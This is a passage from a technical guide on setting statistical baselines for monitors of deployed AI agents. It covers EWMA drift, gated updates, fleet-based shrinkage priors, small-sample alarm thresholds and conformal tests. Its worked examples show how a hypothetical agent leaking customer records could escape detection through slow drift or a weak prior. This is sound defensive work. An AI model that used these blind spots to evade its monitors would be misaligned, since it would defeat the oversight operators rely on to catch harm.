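The last factor makes the limits narrow at first and wider as the average takes in more data. Many charts omit this factor and use the final width from the start. With λ = 0.1 and L = 2.814, the final limits for the support agent's lookups are 4 ± 1.29 calls. With these limits, the first session would have to be 12.9 calls above the target to trigger a signal, compared with 5.6 under the time-varying limits.

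Lucas and Saccucci's fast initial response addresses the same weakness. The operator runs two one-sided averages, one starting halfway from the target to the upper limit and the other halfway to the lower limit. If the process is off target from the beginning, one of the averages soon crosses its limit. Otherwise, the two converge and the operator can drop one. According to Song and colleagues, later work combined this head start with the time-varying limits.

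The table gives the average number of sessions until a signal, using Lucas and Saccucci's figures for λ = 0.1 and constant limits. The second column is for a chart that tests each session separately.

| Rise in average calls per lookup | Separate sessions | EWMA chart | EWMA chart with head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 500 | 500 | 468 |
| 1 call (0.5σ) | 201 | 31 | 24 |
| 2 calls (1σ) | 55 | 10 | 7 |

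The one-call rise matches the earlier example of the support agent that leaks a customer record in every session. A chart with its target set from clean pre-release tests would catch that leak in 24 sessions on average, a little over a day.

A new agent rarely has such a target, though. If the operator estimates it from 20 lookups, its standard error is 0.45 calls, or 0.22σ. In Lucas and Saccucci's figures, a shift of 0.25σ brings a signal after 106 sessions on average instead of 500. An error in the target affects the chart in the same way as a shift in the agent, so an ordinary estimation error can make false alarms about five times as frequent. A chart that is sensitive to small changes therefore needs a more precise baseline than a monitor that flags only extreme sessions.

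### What adapting costs

An EWMA baseline has the opposite weakness, because it adjusts to small changes as they happen. Suppose the agent's average rises by δ each session, and let g be the gap between a new session and the baseline. Each update closes a fraction α of the gap and the drift then adds δ, so the next gap is (1−α)g + δ. The gap stops growing when g = δ/α.

With α = 0.1 and a drift of 0.1σ per session, the gap between the agent's average behaviour and the baseline settles at 1σ. For the support agent, this drift is 0.2 lookup calls per session. After 50 sessions, its average has risen by 5σ, from 4 calls to 14, but a typical session is still only 1σ above the baseline.

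Random variation will push some of these sessions over the threshold. If the monitor used the true σ, about 2.5% of sessions would exceed 3σ once the gap had settled, or about one alarm in the first 50 sessions. But if it estimates the variance with Finch's update, the gaps inflate the estimate. The estimated standard deviation settles near 1.36σ, and the alarm rate falls to about 0.13%, the nominal rate for an agent that isn't drifting.

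A sudden change stays visible only slightly longer. If lookups jump by 4σ and stay there, the expected score falls below 3 after three more sessions, even with a fixed σ, so an operator who misses the first few alarms may not get any more. *From Noise to Signal* describes this baseline normalisation.

### Frozen, rolling and paired references

A longer memory makes slow drift easier to see. The next table shows the distance, in units of σ, between a new session and several references when the average drifts by 0.1σ per session. Each reference had a full history before the drift began.

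| Reference | After 50 sessions | If the drift continues |
|---|---|---|
| EWMA, α = 0.1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| EWMA, α = 0.01 | 4.0 | 10 |
| Rolling window of 140 sessions | 4.1 | 7 |
| Frozen before the drift | 5.0 | No limit |

A rolling window is the unweighted mean of the last w sessions. In the long run it has the same lag and precision as an EWMA with α = 2/(w+1), so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. A window needs more storage, but it drops old sessions completely, and an operator can list which sessions it contains.

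The frozen reference detects drift best but goes out of date fastest. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". It recommends weekly rolling windows for agents that are being actively changed, and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. AWS does not make clear whether a weekly window contains a week of data or moves forward once a week. If it contains a week of data, the support agent's baseline would rest on 140 sessions, half the minimum AWS recommends for an initial baseline.

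This advice reduces false alarms, but it makes drift harder to detect in new agents. They are usually under active iteration, so they get the short window, which absorbs drift faster. At a drift of 0.01σ per session, the support agent moves 6σ in a month. With a one-week window, the gap from the baseline would be only 0.7σ, compared with 3σ for a 30-day window.

The monitor can keep a fast and a slow average of the same feature and track the difference between them. With α = 0.1 and α = 0.01, random variation in that difference has a standard deviation of 0.2σ, because both averages smooth out the noise of single sessions. At the faster drift of 0.1σ per session, the difference passes 0.6σ, three times that standard deviation, after about 15 sessions, and reaches almost 3σ after 50. However, the slow average needs about 200 sessions to settle, which would take a new support agent about ten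 days.

*Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (2026) recommends a similar pairing for models that keep training after release. It advises developers to track drift from both the previous version and a stable reference, along with performance on old tests, and to refresh the fixed test cases when prompts or tools change. For an agent monitor, this would mean keeping a frozen baseline beside the moving one and replacing the frozen baseline only after a known change to the agent.

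A frozen reference is also useful when a language model produces the feature, for example by grading each session for politeness. An update to the grading model can shift every score even if the agent hasn't changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) handles this by having the grading model periodically rescore a set of items that people labelled before monitoring started. The agent cannot affect these items, so any change in their scores must come from the grading model.

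### Keeping suspicious sessions out

A gate protects the baseline by excluding sessions with high scores from its updates. Lucas and Saccucci describe an early version for control charts. A single observation more than about 4σ from the target does not enter the average, and two in a row trigger a signal. They advise against using the rule routinely, because outliers themselves indicate a problem that someone should fix.

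Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, publish a full algorithm for gated updating. It is not an agent monitor. It protects software that follows cars and pedestrians through video against attacks that flood it with phantom objects. It watches six signals, such as the number of objects that the software is following and the share that it manages to match from one frame to the next. For each frame, it works as follows:

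1. It scores each signal against the mean and spread from before that frame. The spread comes from the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median, over up to 120 accepted frames.
2. It adds up the deviations in the suspicious direction, which is upward for counts and downward for match rates.
3. If the total exceeds 6, or if a hard limit on the workload has cut off any input, it leaves the baseline unchanged.
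4. Otherwise, it updates each mean with α = 0.02 and adds the frame to the window.

Scoring starts only after 20 accepted samples, and Gu and colleagues initialise the baseline from data they trust to be free of attacks. In the six video sequences where the attack worked, the hard limit took effect on every attacked frame. Under the published rule, none of those frames could contaminate the baseline.

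Any gate also removes some normal data, which makes the agent look steadier than it is. Suppose the monitor estimates the standard deviation of a normally distributed feature only from accepted sessions. A gate at three estimated standard deviations lowers the estimate by 1.5%. With a gate at two, the lower estimate tightens the gate, which lowers the estimate further. The estimate settles at about 0.73 of the true value, and the gate then rejects about 15% of normal sessions instead of the intended 4.6%.

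A gate does little about slow drift. In the earlier example, the agent moved 5σ while a typical session stayed 1σ from the baseline, so most of those sessions would pass a gate at 3σ.

### When a gate shuts out a new normal

The gate stops abrupt changes, including legitimate ones. Suppose the operator tells the support agent to check several more records before it answers, and lookups rise from 4 calls to 16, an increase of 6σ. With the gate at 3σ, only about 1 in 740 of the new sessions enters the baseline. At 20 sessions a day, that is one every 37 days, and the monitor raises an alarm on nearly all the others. The baseline would adapt to a smaller rise of 3.5σ, because 31% of sessions would pass at first and pull it upward.

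The same thing can happen even if the agent doesn't change. If the warm-up contained only lookups, the gate rejects the first research session and every typical one after it, so the baseline never includes research. A change in the mix of tasks has the same effect when it introduces a kind of work the baseline has never included.

When Gu and colleagues lowered the alarm threshold from 6 to 4 in *TrackShield*, the system responded to 99.8% of frames in unattacked video, and the hard limit took effect on all of them. Under the published rule, no frame could then update the baseline. This lock-out explains why the alarm could not end by itself, though the paper does not test this directly. Tracking accuracy fell from 56.5% to 17.4%. Gu and colleagues attribute the fall to a rule that deletes newly detected objects during a sustained alarm, and a milder version of that rule restored the accuracy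 in a separate test.

A monitor can avoid a lock-out by limiting how far a suspicious session moves the baseline instead of rejecting the session. If it treats every deviation above 3σ as exactly 3σ, then with α = 0.1 each such session moves the mean by 0.3σ. After a jump from 4 to 16 calls, the new level would fall within the threshold after about ten sessions, but ten sessions of misbehaviour would move the baseline just as far.

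The scores alone cannot distinguish an agent with new instructions from a compromised one, so the monitor needs other evidence. A record of changes to the agent is the easiest to obtain. If lookups become longer an hour after an operator rewrites the instructions, the operator can check a few traces and start a new baseline. If nobody changed anything, the monitor should not update the baseline while someone investigates.

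In *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift detector for agents, users mark each alert as true or false, and the detector proposes new reference examples based on their answers. Before adopting these, it runs the old and new sets through the same test and compares the results. The test uses 100 synthetic prompts, half on task and half off task, so it can catch a clearly worse reference set but may miss one that now allows a rare kind of misuse.

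## Borrowing from other agents and earlier tests: shrinkage toward a prior

Shrinkage moves an estimate made from a few sessions toward a prior, which is what the operator assumes about the agent before seeing its own data. The prior has less influence as sessions accumulate, at a rate that depends on how much similar agents differ from each other. An EWMA that starts from the average of similar agents reduces the weight of that average at a fixed rate, however much the agents differ.

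Suppose a company runs a fleet of customer-support agents. The agents' true average numbers of calls per lookup session have a mean of μ₀ = 5 and a standard deviation of τ = 1. Each agent's call count also varies between sessions, with a standard deviation of σ = 2, as before. The agent from the running example joins this fleet and averages 3.0 calls over its first five lookup sessions. Its baseline could be set to its own average of 3, the fleet's average of 5 or a value in between.

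### How much weight the prior gets

Let the estimate be w·x̄ + (1−w)μ₀, where x̄ is the agent's own average over n sessions and w is its weight. Two things can make this estimate wrong. The average x̄ has a sampling variance of σ²/n, and the agent's true mean differs from the fleet mean with variance τ². The expected squared error is therefore

w²σ²/n + (1−w)²τ²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n). Multiplying top and bottom by n/τ² turns this into w = n/(n + κ), with κ = σ²/τ², and the estimate becomes

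(n·x̄ + κμ₀)/(n + κ)

The prior strength κ is the number of sessions that the prior counts for. Here it is 4/1 = 4, so the estimate is (5 × 3.0 + 4 × 5)/9 = 3.89 calls. The agent's own average has an expected squared error of σ²/n = 0.80. The shrunken estimate has an expected squared error of σ²/(n + κ) = 0.44, as if the monitor had seen nine sessions instead of five. If both distributions are normal, the same formula gives the Bayesian posterior mean, and 0.44 is the posterior variance.

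The 0.44 is an average over all agents such a fleet might contain. For an agent whose true mean lies d calls from the fleet mean, the expected squared error is 0.25 + 0.20d², which exceeds 0.80 once d is greater than 1.67. About 9% of agents in a normally distributed fleet are that far from the mean, and shrinkage makes their baselines worse.

### Estimating the prior from the fleet

An operator rarely knows μ₀ and τ. Empirical Bayes estimates them from the other agents' data and uses the estimates to set the prior. The fleet mean μ₀ is easy to estimate. To estimate τ, the operator has to subtract σ²/n from the variance of the agents' observed averages, because sampling error makes those averages vary more than the true means do.

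With 12 agents and 20 lookups each, the sampling variance of each average is 4/20 = 0.2. If the 12 averages have a variance of 1.2, the estimate of τ² is 1.0 and κ is 4. This estimate is rough with only 12 agents, and one standard error either way would put κ anywhere from about 2.6 to 8.2. The imprecision matters little, because if the right value is 4, using 2.6 or 8.2 for the new agent raises the expected squared error from 0.44 to only 0.46 or 0.50. It is more serious if subtracting the sampling variance leaves zero or less, as can happen in a small fleet, because κ is then infinite and the new agent's own data never affect its estimate.

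The theory behind this goes back to *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean* (Stein, 1956), which proved that separate averages are not the best way to estimate several normal means if the aim is to minimise total squared error. James and Stein (1961) gave a rule that does better. In the version that shrinks toward the grand mean, each of N averages gets the weight 1 − (N−3)/S, where S is the sum of their squared deviations from the grand mean, divided by the sampling variance. For the 12 agents, S is 66 and the weight is 0.86, close to the 20/(20 + 4) = 0.83 from the formula above.

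With four or more means, this rule has a lower expected total error than the separate averages whatever the true means are, although the gain is small if those means don't cluster. The proof assumes normal data with equal, known variances. If a new agent has only five sessions and the rest of the fleet is well observed, the variances of their averages are unequal, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply, but the weighted average can still be used.

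*James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the gain from shrinkage with partly artificial data on 18 baseball players. It uses each player's first 90 at-bats to predict his batting average over the rest of the 1970 season, about 370 more at-bats. Shrinkage cut the total squared error roughly in half, from 0.0425 to 0.0218.

The chapter then simulates 1,000 such seasons and finds that shrinkage does worse for four of the 18 players, the two best hitters and the two worst. The largest loss is for Roberto Clemente, whose typical error rises from 0.049 to 0.077. All 1,000 shrunken estimates of his average are too low. James and Stein's guarantee covers the total error over the group, so it is of little help to someone operating a single unusual agent, because all of that operator's false alarms come from that agent's own baseline.

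### Counts, tool shares and variances

The normal formula suits averages, and similar formulas exist for other features. For counts of rare events, such as tool errors per session, the usual model is a Poisson distribution whose rate varies between agents according to a gamma distribution. If the gamma distribution has shape a and rate b, its mean is a/b, and the estimate after n sessions is (a + total errors)/(b + n). This is the same weighted average, with b as the prior strength. If the fleet averages 0.5 errors per session and b = 4, an agent with no errors in five sessions gets an estimate of 2/9, or about 0.22, instead of zero.

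A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean. The distribution therefore fits the support agent's lookups (mean 4, variance 4) but not the agent's research sessions (mean 30, variance 64), which vary too much.

For tool shares, the standard choice is the Dirichlet-multinomial model. A tool that accounts for nₖ of an agent's N calls, and a share qₖ of the fleet's, gets the estimated share

(nₖ + κqₖ)/(N + κ)

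This is a principled version of the small invented count mentioned earlier. If the support agent's first 20 calls include no refund, a fleet share of 5% with κ = 20 still gives refunds a baseline share of 2.5%.

Variances need shrinkage as well, since a few sessions determine them poorly. Smyth (2004), in *Linear Models and Empirical Bayes Methods for Assessing Differential Expression*, worked this out for experiments that measure thousands of genes on only a few samples each. If s² is the variance estimated from one gene's data with d degrees of freedom, and the other genes suggest a variance s₀² worth d₀ degrees of freedom, the combined estimate is

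(d₀s₀² + d·s²)/(d₀ + d)

If the true standard deviation is 2, five lookups have a 9% chance of giving an estimate of 1 or less. If the estimate is 1 and the fleet-based value is 2 with d₀ = 6, the combined variance is (6 × 4 + 4 × 1)/10 = 2.8, which is a standard deviation of 1.67. Smyth also showed that a test statistic built on the combined variance follows a t-distribution with d₀ + d degrees of freedom. Here that is 10 instead of 4, so the tails are much thinner.

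### Scoring with the predictive distribution

A better estimate of the mean is still an estimate, and the score has to allow for that. The monitor compares a new session with what it expects to see next, which depends on both the variation between sessions and the remaining uncertainty about the mean. For the normal model, this predictive distribution has the shrunken mean as its centre and a variance of

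σ² + σ²/(n + κ)

For the support agent, the variance is 4 + 0.44 and the standard deviation is 2.11. A lookup with 10 calls then scores (10 − 3.89)/2.11 = 2.90. If the monitor divides by 2 instead, as though 3.89 were the exact mean, the score is 3.06, which exceeds a threshold of 3 and triggers an alarm. Averaged over such agents, this raises the false-alarm rate from the nominal 0.135% to 0.22%. Without the prior, treating the five-session average as exact would raise it to 0.31%.

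The difference is larger for rare counts. For the agent with no errors in five sessions, a Poisson distribution with a rate of 0.22 gives a 0.15% chance of three or more errors in the next session. The predictive distribution, a negative binomial for this model, gives a 0.37% chance.

Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, tested a predictive correction on Amazon product reviews. They built a reference for each product from its first 120 ratings, shrunk toward the ratings of other products. They then measured how far later ratings were from that reference and subtracted the distance expected by chance. The remainder should have averaged zero on later reviews they had not altered, but it averaged 0.123 stars when they treated the reference as exact and 0.104 when they allowed for its uncertainty.

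The predictive correction removed only about 15% of the false signal in this case. Guo and colleagues attribute the rest to real changes in ratings over time, and it did grow from the first block of later reviews to the second. The correction should matter more for an agent with five sessions than for a product with 120 ratings, but it cannot account for changes in the agent's work.

### RiskGate and the cost of a strong prior

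Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, use shrinkage in RiskGate, a system that monitors AI agents and can block their actions. RiskGate divides activity into segments by tool and service tier, and mixes each segment's distribution with a global one:

baseline = λ × segment + (1−λ) × global, where λ = N/(N + κ)

N is the number of observations in the segment. This formula is another form of the one for tool shares. Marín and Chaudhary set κ to 500 for transaction outcomes and 300 for tool calls. They call these values heuristic defaults and recommend cross-validation on an operator's own traffic. They give worked examples but leave measuring detection and false-alarm rates to later work.

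RiskGate pools segments, but the same rule could pool an agent with its fleet. At 20 sessions a day, the support agent makes about 132 calls, so its own data would carry half the weight after a little over two days and 90% after about 20. An agent that runs twice a week would need five months to reach half.

Marín and Chaudhary set κ to roughly 1.5 to 2 times the length of RiskGate's monitoring window, which is 300 outcomes or 200 calls. This bases the prior's strength on how much recent behaviour the system examines, whereas the derivation above bases it on how much agents differ. In the Dirichlet model, a prior strength of κ implies that a tool's share q varies between agents with a standard deviation of √(q(1−q)/(κ + 1)). For a 5% share and κ = 300, this is 1.3 percentage points, so the operator implicitly assumes that nearly every agent makes between 2% and 9% of its calls to that tool.

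That assumption is false for a refunds specialist that sends 60% of its calls to the refund tool, while the fleet sends 5%. After 30 calls, λ is 30/330, or 0.09, and the baseline share of refunds is 0.09 × 60% + 0.91 × 5%, about 10%. With calls grouped into refunds and everything else, the agent's normal work diverges from this baseline by 1.08 bits, well above the 0.085-bit threshold in one of the paper's worked examples. At that threshold, the specialist would look anomalous until it had made about 665 calls.

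Since RiskGate blocks actions when the divergence is too high, the specialist might not be able to do its job. Marín and Chaudhary describe a similar loop, in which sparse early data lead to strict thresholds, which lead to more blocks and more apparent anomalies. RiskGate's automatic controller can tighten thresholds but not loosen them, so recovery depends on a person or on a slower component that learns thresholds from feedback.

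Setting the prior strength κ from the actual spread would avoid most of this. If refund shares in the fleet have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, κ is about 4, and the specialist's baseline after 30 calls is 54%. Operators can also choose κ by testing, as Guo and colleagues did when they tried values from 0 to 160 on held-out reviews and settled on 20. An operator could replay the first weeks of each existing agent as if it were new, with a prior from the rest of the fleet, and keep the κ that gives the most accurate false-alarm rate.

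However, a weak prior gives less protection against an agent that misbehaves from the start. The leaking agent described earlier sends a message to an outside address in 20% of its calls. If the rest of the fleet never does this, κ = 300 keeps the baseline share of outside messages at 1.8% after 30 calls, so the leak still stands out. With κ = 4, the baseline share is already 18%. The detector therefore flags both the legitimate specialist and the agent that has misbehaved since its first session under a strong prior, and soon accepts both under a weak one.

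### Where a prior can come from

Other agents are only one source, and some new agents have no fleet to join.

| Source | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Similar agents in service | Both the centre and the spread, from live work | The new agent may do a different job, and a fault common to the whole fleet looks normal |
| Previous version of the agent | Detailed data on the same users and tasks | The change of version may have altered the behaviour |
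| Pre-deployment tests | Data from the new agent itself | Testers choose the tasks, so the mix differs from live use |
| Written specification | Permitted tools, intended tasks and expected volumes | It contains no measurements |

Tests are the only source that shows how this particular agent behaves, but their averages can be misleading. If testers give the support agent equal numbers of lookups and research sessions, it averages 17 calls per session, compared with 6.6 in live use, where the mix of sessions is different. The averages for each kind of session are safer to carry over than the overall average, though their accuracy still depends on whether the test cases are as varied and messy as real ones.

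A specification can supply numbers if its author is willing to state a range. If an operator is 95% sure that an agent's lookups will average between 3 and 7 calls, the corresponding normal prior has μ₀ = 5 and τ of about 1. This prior counts for as much as four sessions of data, the same as the fleet prior above. People often state ranges that are too narrow, which can give the prior far too much weight, because halving τ makes it count for four times as many sessions.

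### Carrying a baseline across versions

The previous version usually has far more data than any other source, and at full weight that data would overwhelm the new agent's own record. A power prior discounts the old data by raising its likelihood to a power a between 0 and 1. For a normal mean, n₀ old sessions then count as a·n₀ sessions. The monitor pools old and new data when a = 1 and discards the old data when a = 0.

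The right discount depends on how much a change of version usually shifts the average. If past changes moved it with a standard deviation of τᵥ, the old data have a prior strength of

σ²/(τᵥ² + σ²/n₀)

Suppose the old version completed 600 lookups that averaged 4.0 calls. If changes usually shift the mean by about half a call, those 600 lookups count as much as 16 new ones, so *a* is about 0.026. If changes usually shift it by two calls, they count as much as one. The table shows the estimated mean when the new version's lookups average 6.0 calls.

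| New lookups | Keep all old data | Count old data as 16 sessions | Discard old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.02 | 4.48 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 4.15 | 5.52 | 6.0 |

If the change is real, pooling the old and new data leaves the baseline almost two calls too low after 50 sessions. Discarding the old data gives the right answer in this table only because the five new lookups happen to match the new average. Where changes are typically half a call, discarding the old data gives an expected squared error of 0.80 after five sessions, while discounting them gives 0.19.

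*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) requires operators to discard the baseline whenever the underlying model changes and to suspend the agent until new validation runs have supplied another. This is reasonable for the paper's main feature, embeddings of the agent's written reasoning, because a new model may phrase everything differently. It is also reasonable for call counts, because Mehta found eightfold differences in run length between models. Differences that large make τᵥ so large that the old model's discounted data would have almost no weight in the new baseline.

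The argument is weaker for features that depend mainly on the agent's job and permissions. After a model upgrade, a refunds agent will probably still issue refunds and can still reach only the systems its operator has opened to it. The operator can discard the old call counts and text embeddings but keep the tool shares with reduced weight. A small edit to the instructions may justify slightly reducing the weight of every feature, unless the edit changes the task.

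### When the agents are not alike

Shrinkage toward a fleet mean treats the agents as exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. In practice, this assumes that the operator knows nothing beforehand that would single one agent out, which is false for the refunds specialist. If all the agents are equally busy, and one in twelve sends 60% of its calls to the refund tool while the others never use it, the fleet average is 5%, which describes none of them well.

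*Learning Across Experiments and Time* (Li, 2025) identifies the same weakness in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users. Its error formula adds the squared distance between the prior's centre and the group's true centre to the spread within the group. Suppose billing agents average 8 calls per lookup, with the same spread of 1 between them. If the monitor shrinks a new billing agent's estimate toward the fleet mean of 5 with κ = 4, the expected squared error after five sessions is 2.2, almost three times the error of the agent's own average.

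Li's remedy is to shrink each experiment's estimate toward those of a small group of similar experiments. The method first selects 30 experiments with similar traffic, then narrows these to between 6 and 20 with similar results. It measures similarity on held-out estimates so that the same random error doesn't affect both the choice of group and the final estimate. Li tested this on simulations built from 78 experiments at the fashion retailer ASOS. Compared with no shrinkage, a single global prior reduced the error by 1.2%, while shrinking toward similar experiments reduced it by up to 27.2%. The test covered one metric at one company and used approximate values for the true effects, which were unknown.

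A new agent has produced few results to compare with those of other agents, so its operator has to group it by what is known on the first day, such as its purpose, tools, instructions and underlying model. Narrower groups contain more similar agents, but fewer of them. With six agents at 20 lookups each, the group mean has a standard error of 0.45 calls, the same as the standard error of the average of 20 lookups from the new agent itself.

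Grouping fails when the agent differs from its group in a way that its description doesn't reveal. A prior with heavier tails reduces the resulting error. A normal prior pulls the estimate harder the further the observed average is from the prior mean, so if the first five lookups average 12 calls, the estimate is 8.9. With a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale, the most probable value is about 11.5. For the original average of 3.0, the results are nearly the same, 3.85 with the normal prior and 3.89 with the t-distribution.

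A simpler safeguard is to let shrinkage move the estimate by at most one standard error. In the baseball simulation, this rule lowered Clemente's typical error from 0.077 to 0.056 and kept most of the gain from shrinkage for the other players. Variances can also have outliers, and *Package 'limma'*, the software's manual, cites 2016 work by Phipson and colleagues on protecting the estimated prior against unusually variable genes.

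Before combining the prior and the data, the operator can check whether they conflict. If the prior is right, the average of five lookups should be about 5, with a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²/n) = 1.34. An average of 3.0 is 1.5 standard deviations away and raises no concern, but an average of 12 is 5.2 standard deviations away and suggests a conflict. For the refunds specialist, the prior with κ = 300 predicts 1.5 refund calls in the first 30 calls, with a standard deviation of 1.25. The agent makes 18, which is about 13 standard deviations above the prediction.

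Early on, such checks catch only large conflicts. After five sessions, an agent whose true average is 8 calls per lookup, three standard deviations from the fleet mean, would fail a three-sigma check only about 13% of the time.

If the monitor automatically drops the prior when there is a conflict, the leaking agent gets a baseline in which leaking is normal. A person should therefore decide whether to keep the prior, and can often do so from the agent's specification. If the specification names refunds as the agent's main job, the operator can replace the fleet prior with a weaker one. If it doesn't mention sending customer records to outside addresses, the operator should keep the prior and investigate the agent.

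## Setting an alarm threshold from a small baseline

A threshold of three standard deviations gives the intended false-alarm rate only if the monitor uses the feature's true mean and standard deviation. For a normally distributed feature, that rate is 0.27% of normal sessions (about 1 in 370), counting deviations in both directions. A new agent's monitor has to estimate the mean and standard deviation from a few sessions. If it treats the estimates as exact, it can raise many times more false alarms than intended.

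### Why three standard deviations is too tight

Let x̄ and s be the mean and standard deviation of n baseline sessions, and let x be a new, normal session. As in the predictive distribution described earlier, but without a prior, x − x̄ has variance σ²(1 + 1/n). Dividing by s instead of σ gives a t-distribution with n−1 degrees of freedom, whose tails are heavier because s is sometimes much too small. The average false-alarm rate is therefore

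P(|tₙ₋₁| > 3/√(1 + 1/n))

| Baseline sessions | Average false-alarm rate | Rate for the unluckiest tenth of baselines | Multiple of s that restores 0.27% on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2% | 12% or more | 7.25 |
| 10 | 1.9% | 4.1% or more | 4.29 |
| 20 | 0.9% | 1.9% or more | 3.53 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.9% or more | 3.19 |
| 200 | 0.3% | 0.5% or more | 3.05 |

A monitor that flags only unusually high values has half the average false-alarm rate in each row. Most of the excess comes from error in s, since error in the mean alone would raise the five-session rate only to 0.6%.

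An operator has only one baseline, which may be much better or worse than average. With ten sessions, s is less than 0.68σ in one baseline out of ten. The nominal three-sigma threshold is then at most 2.04σ from the mean, and at least 4.1% of normal sessions exceed it. In another tenth of baselines, s is more than 1.28σ. If the mean is right, the threshold then lies beyond 3.8σ and fewer than 1 in 7,000 normal sessions cause a false alarm, but the monitor also misses many real anomalies. *On the design of control charts with guaranteed conditional performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) calls this difference between baselines practitioner-to-practitioner variation. The operator cannot tell from ten sessions which kind of baseline they have.

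All these figures assume a normal distribution, but a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4 fits lookup calls better. Under the Poisson distribution, 0.28% of lookups exceed 10 calls, which is three standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.135% under a normal distribution. This discrepancy is what Does and colleagues call model error. More data do not reduce it unless the assumed distribution also changes.

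### Twelve features at once

Monitors usually watch more than one feature. With twelve independent features and exact three-sigma limits, the chance that a normal session exceeds at least one limit is 1 − (1 − 0.0027)¹², or 3.2%. Estimating the limits from ten baseline sessions raises that chance to about 20%, so the support agent, at 20 sessions a day, would average about four false alarms a day.

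Features often move together. A session with more tool calls, for example, usually also takes longer. This makes the total false-alarm rate lower than it would be if the features were independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the intended total rate by the number of features, which keeps the total within that rate however the features are related. For twelve features and a total of 0.27%, each feature gets 0.0225%. The threshold is then 3.7σ with exact limits, or 6.2 estimated standard deviations with limits estimated from ten baseline sessions.

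Another approach combines the features into one distance that accounts for their correlations. This needs more data, because twelve features have 78 variances and covariances to estimate, and the standard distance cannot even be computed from fewer than 13 sessions.

### Prediction limits

The last column of the table gives the correction for a single feature. A prediction limit replaces the fixed multiple of three with one that depends on the sample size:

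x̄ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n)

Here t is chosen so that a t-distributed variable with n−1 degrees of freedom falls outside ±t with probability equal to the intended false-alarm rate. The idea is old. SAS's *Short Run Process Control* credits Hillier (1969) with modified limits for factory processes that have just started and have fewer than 25 groups of measurements.

The correction makes the monitor less sensitive. If ten lookups have a mean of 4 calls and a standard deviation of 2, the upper limit is 12.6 calls, so the 12-call lookup from the earlier example no longer triggers an alarm. The same estimates from 20 lookups would give a limit of 11.1, and the 12-call lookup would trigger an alarm again. Combining the agent's own variance with the fleet prior described earlier also reduces the multiple, from 7.25 to about 4.2 for five sessions.

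Prediction limits give the right false-alarm rate only on average over all possible baselines. A stricter criterion, which Does and colleagues prefer, requires a large share of baselines, such as 90%, to keep the rate at or below the intended level. For a monitor that scores individual sessions, limits that meet this criterion form a tolerance interval. To be 90% sure that the rate is no higher than 0.27%, the monitor needs limits about 4.6 standard deviations from the baseline mean with ten baseline sessions and 3.9 with 20, compared with 4.29 and 3.53 for prediction limits.

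### Self-starting charts

A prediction limit can also grow with the data. A self-starting chart scores each new session against all earlier ones, converts the result to a common scale and then adds the session to the baseline. Hawkins introduced a version for cumulative-sum charts in 1987, and Quesenberry published his Q chart in 1991. For the rth session, the Q chart plots

Qᵣ = Φ⁻¹{Gᵣ₋₂[√((r−1)/r)·(xᵣ − x̄ᵣ₋₁)/sᵣ₋₁]}

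where G is the cumulative t-distribution with r−2 degrees of freedom and Φ⁻¹ converts its probability to a normal score. A lookup that is four estimated standard deviations above the mean gets a Q of 2.3 if the baseline has five sessions and 3.3 if it has 20. A fixed threshold of 3 therefore has the same false-alarm rate throughout.

The chart can start with the third session. Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, notes that successive Q values are independent if the process is stable and normally distributed. False alarms then don't cluster the way they do when every session is compared with the same faulty baseline.

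Like an EWMA baseline, a self-starting chart absorbs real changes. If an agent's behaviour shifts after ten sessions and nobody acts on the first alarms, ten sessions later half the baseline comes from the new behaviour, and the gap between the baseline mean and the new mean has halved. *Self-Starting Multivariate Control Charts For Location And Scale* (Maboudou-Tchao and Hawkins, 2011) extends the method to several features at once, tracking their means and covariances.

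### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods avoid the assumption of a normal distribution by using ranks. The monitor scores n baseline sessions and compares a new session's score S with theirs. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, give the standard formula:

p = (1 + number of baseline scores ≥ S)/(n + 1)

If the new session is exchangeable with the n baseline sessions, its score is equally likely to take any of the n+1 ranks. An alarm at p ≤ 0.01 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, whatever the distribution of the scores. If the task mix changes, the guarantee no longer holds unless the monitor can reweight the baseline to match.

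With n baseline sessions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n+1), so a 1% alarm needs at least 99 sessions, or five days of the support agent's work. With 20 sessions, p can't fall below 4.8%, so even a lookup with 1,000 calls could not trigger a 1% alarm. Testing twelve features with a Bonferroni correction would need 1,199 sessions, or 60 days.

The sessions used to rank a new score have to be separate from the ones used to define the score. If a monitor estimates a mean and standard deviation from 99 sessions and then ranks a new z-score against the z-scores of the same sessions, the comparison is unfair, because those sessions helped determine the mean and the new session did not. Split conformal testing avoids this by fitting the score on one set of sessions and ranking against another. A raw call count needs no fitting, so all the sessions can be used for ranking.

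The guaranteed false-alarm rate is again an average over baselines. With 99 sessions, the 1% alarm goes off when a new session scores higher than all of them. The actual false-alarm rate depends on how extreme the highest baseline score is, and there is a 13.5% chance (0.98⁹⁹) that the rate exceeds 2%. With the same rule, the operator needs 230 sessions to be 90% sure that the rate is at most 1%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) provides corrected p-values that allow for the particular baseline, but using them detects fewer outliers on average.

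Deng and Fu examine replacing the minimum p-value, 1/(n+1), with a random number between zero and 1/(n+1), which makes a 1% alarm threshold possible with a baseline of any size. The false-alarm rate is exactly 1%, but with 20 baseline sessions, a session that scores higher than all of them triggers the alarm only 21% of the time. That chance is the same whether a lookup makes one more call than the previous record or makes 1,000 calls. Deng and Fu conclude that randomisation doesn't generally substitute for more baseline data.

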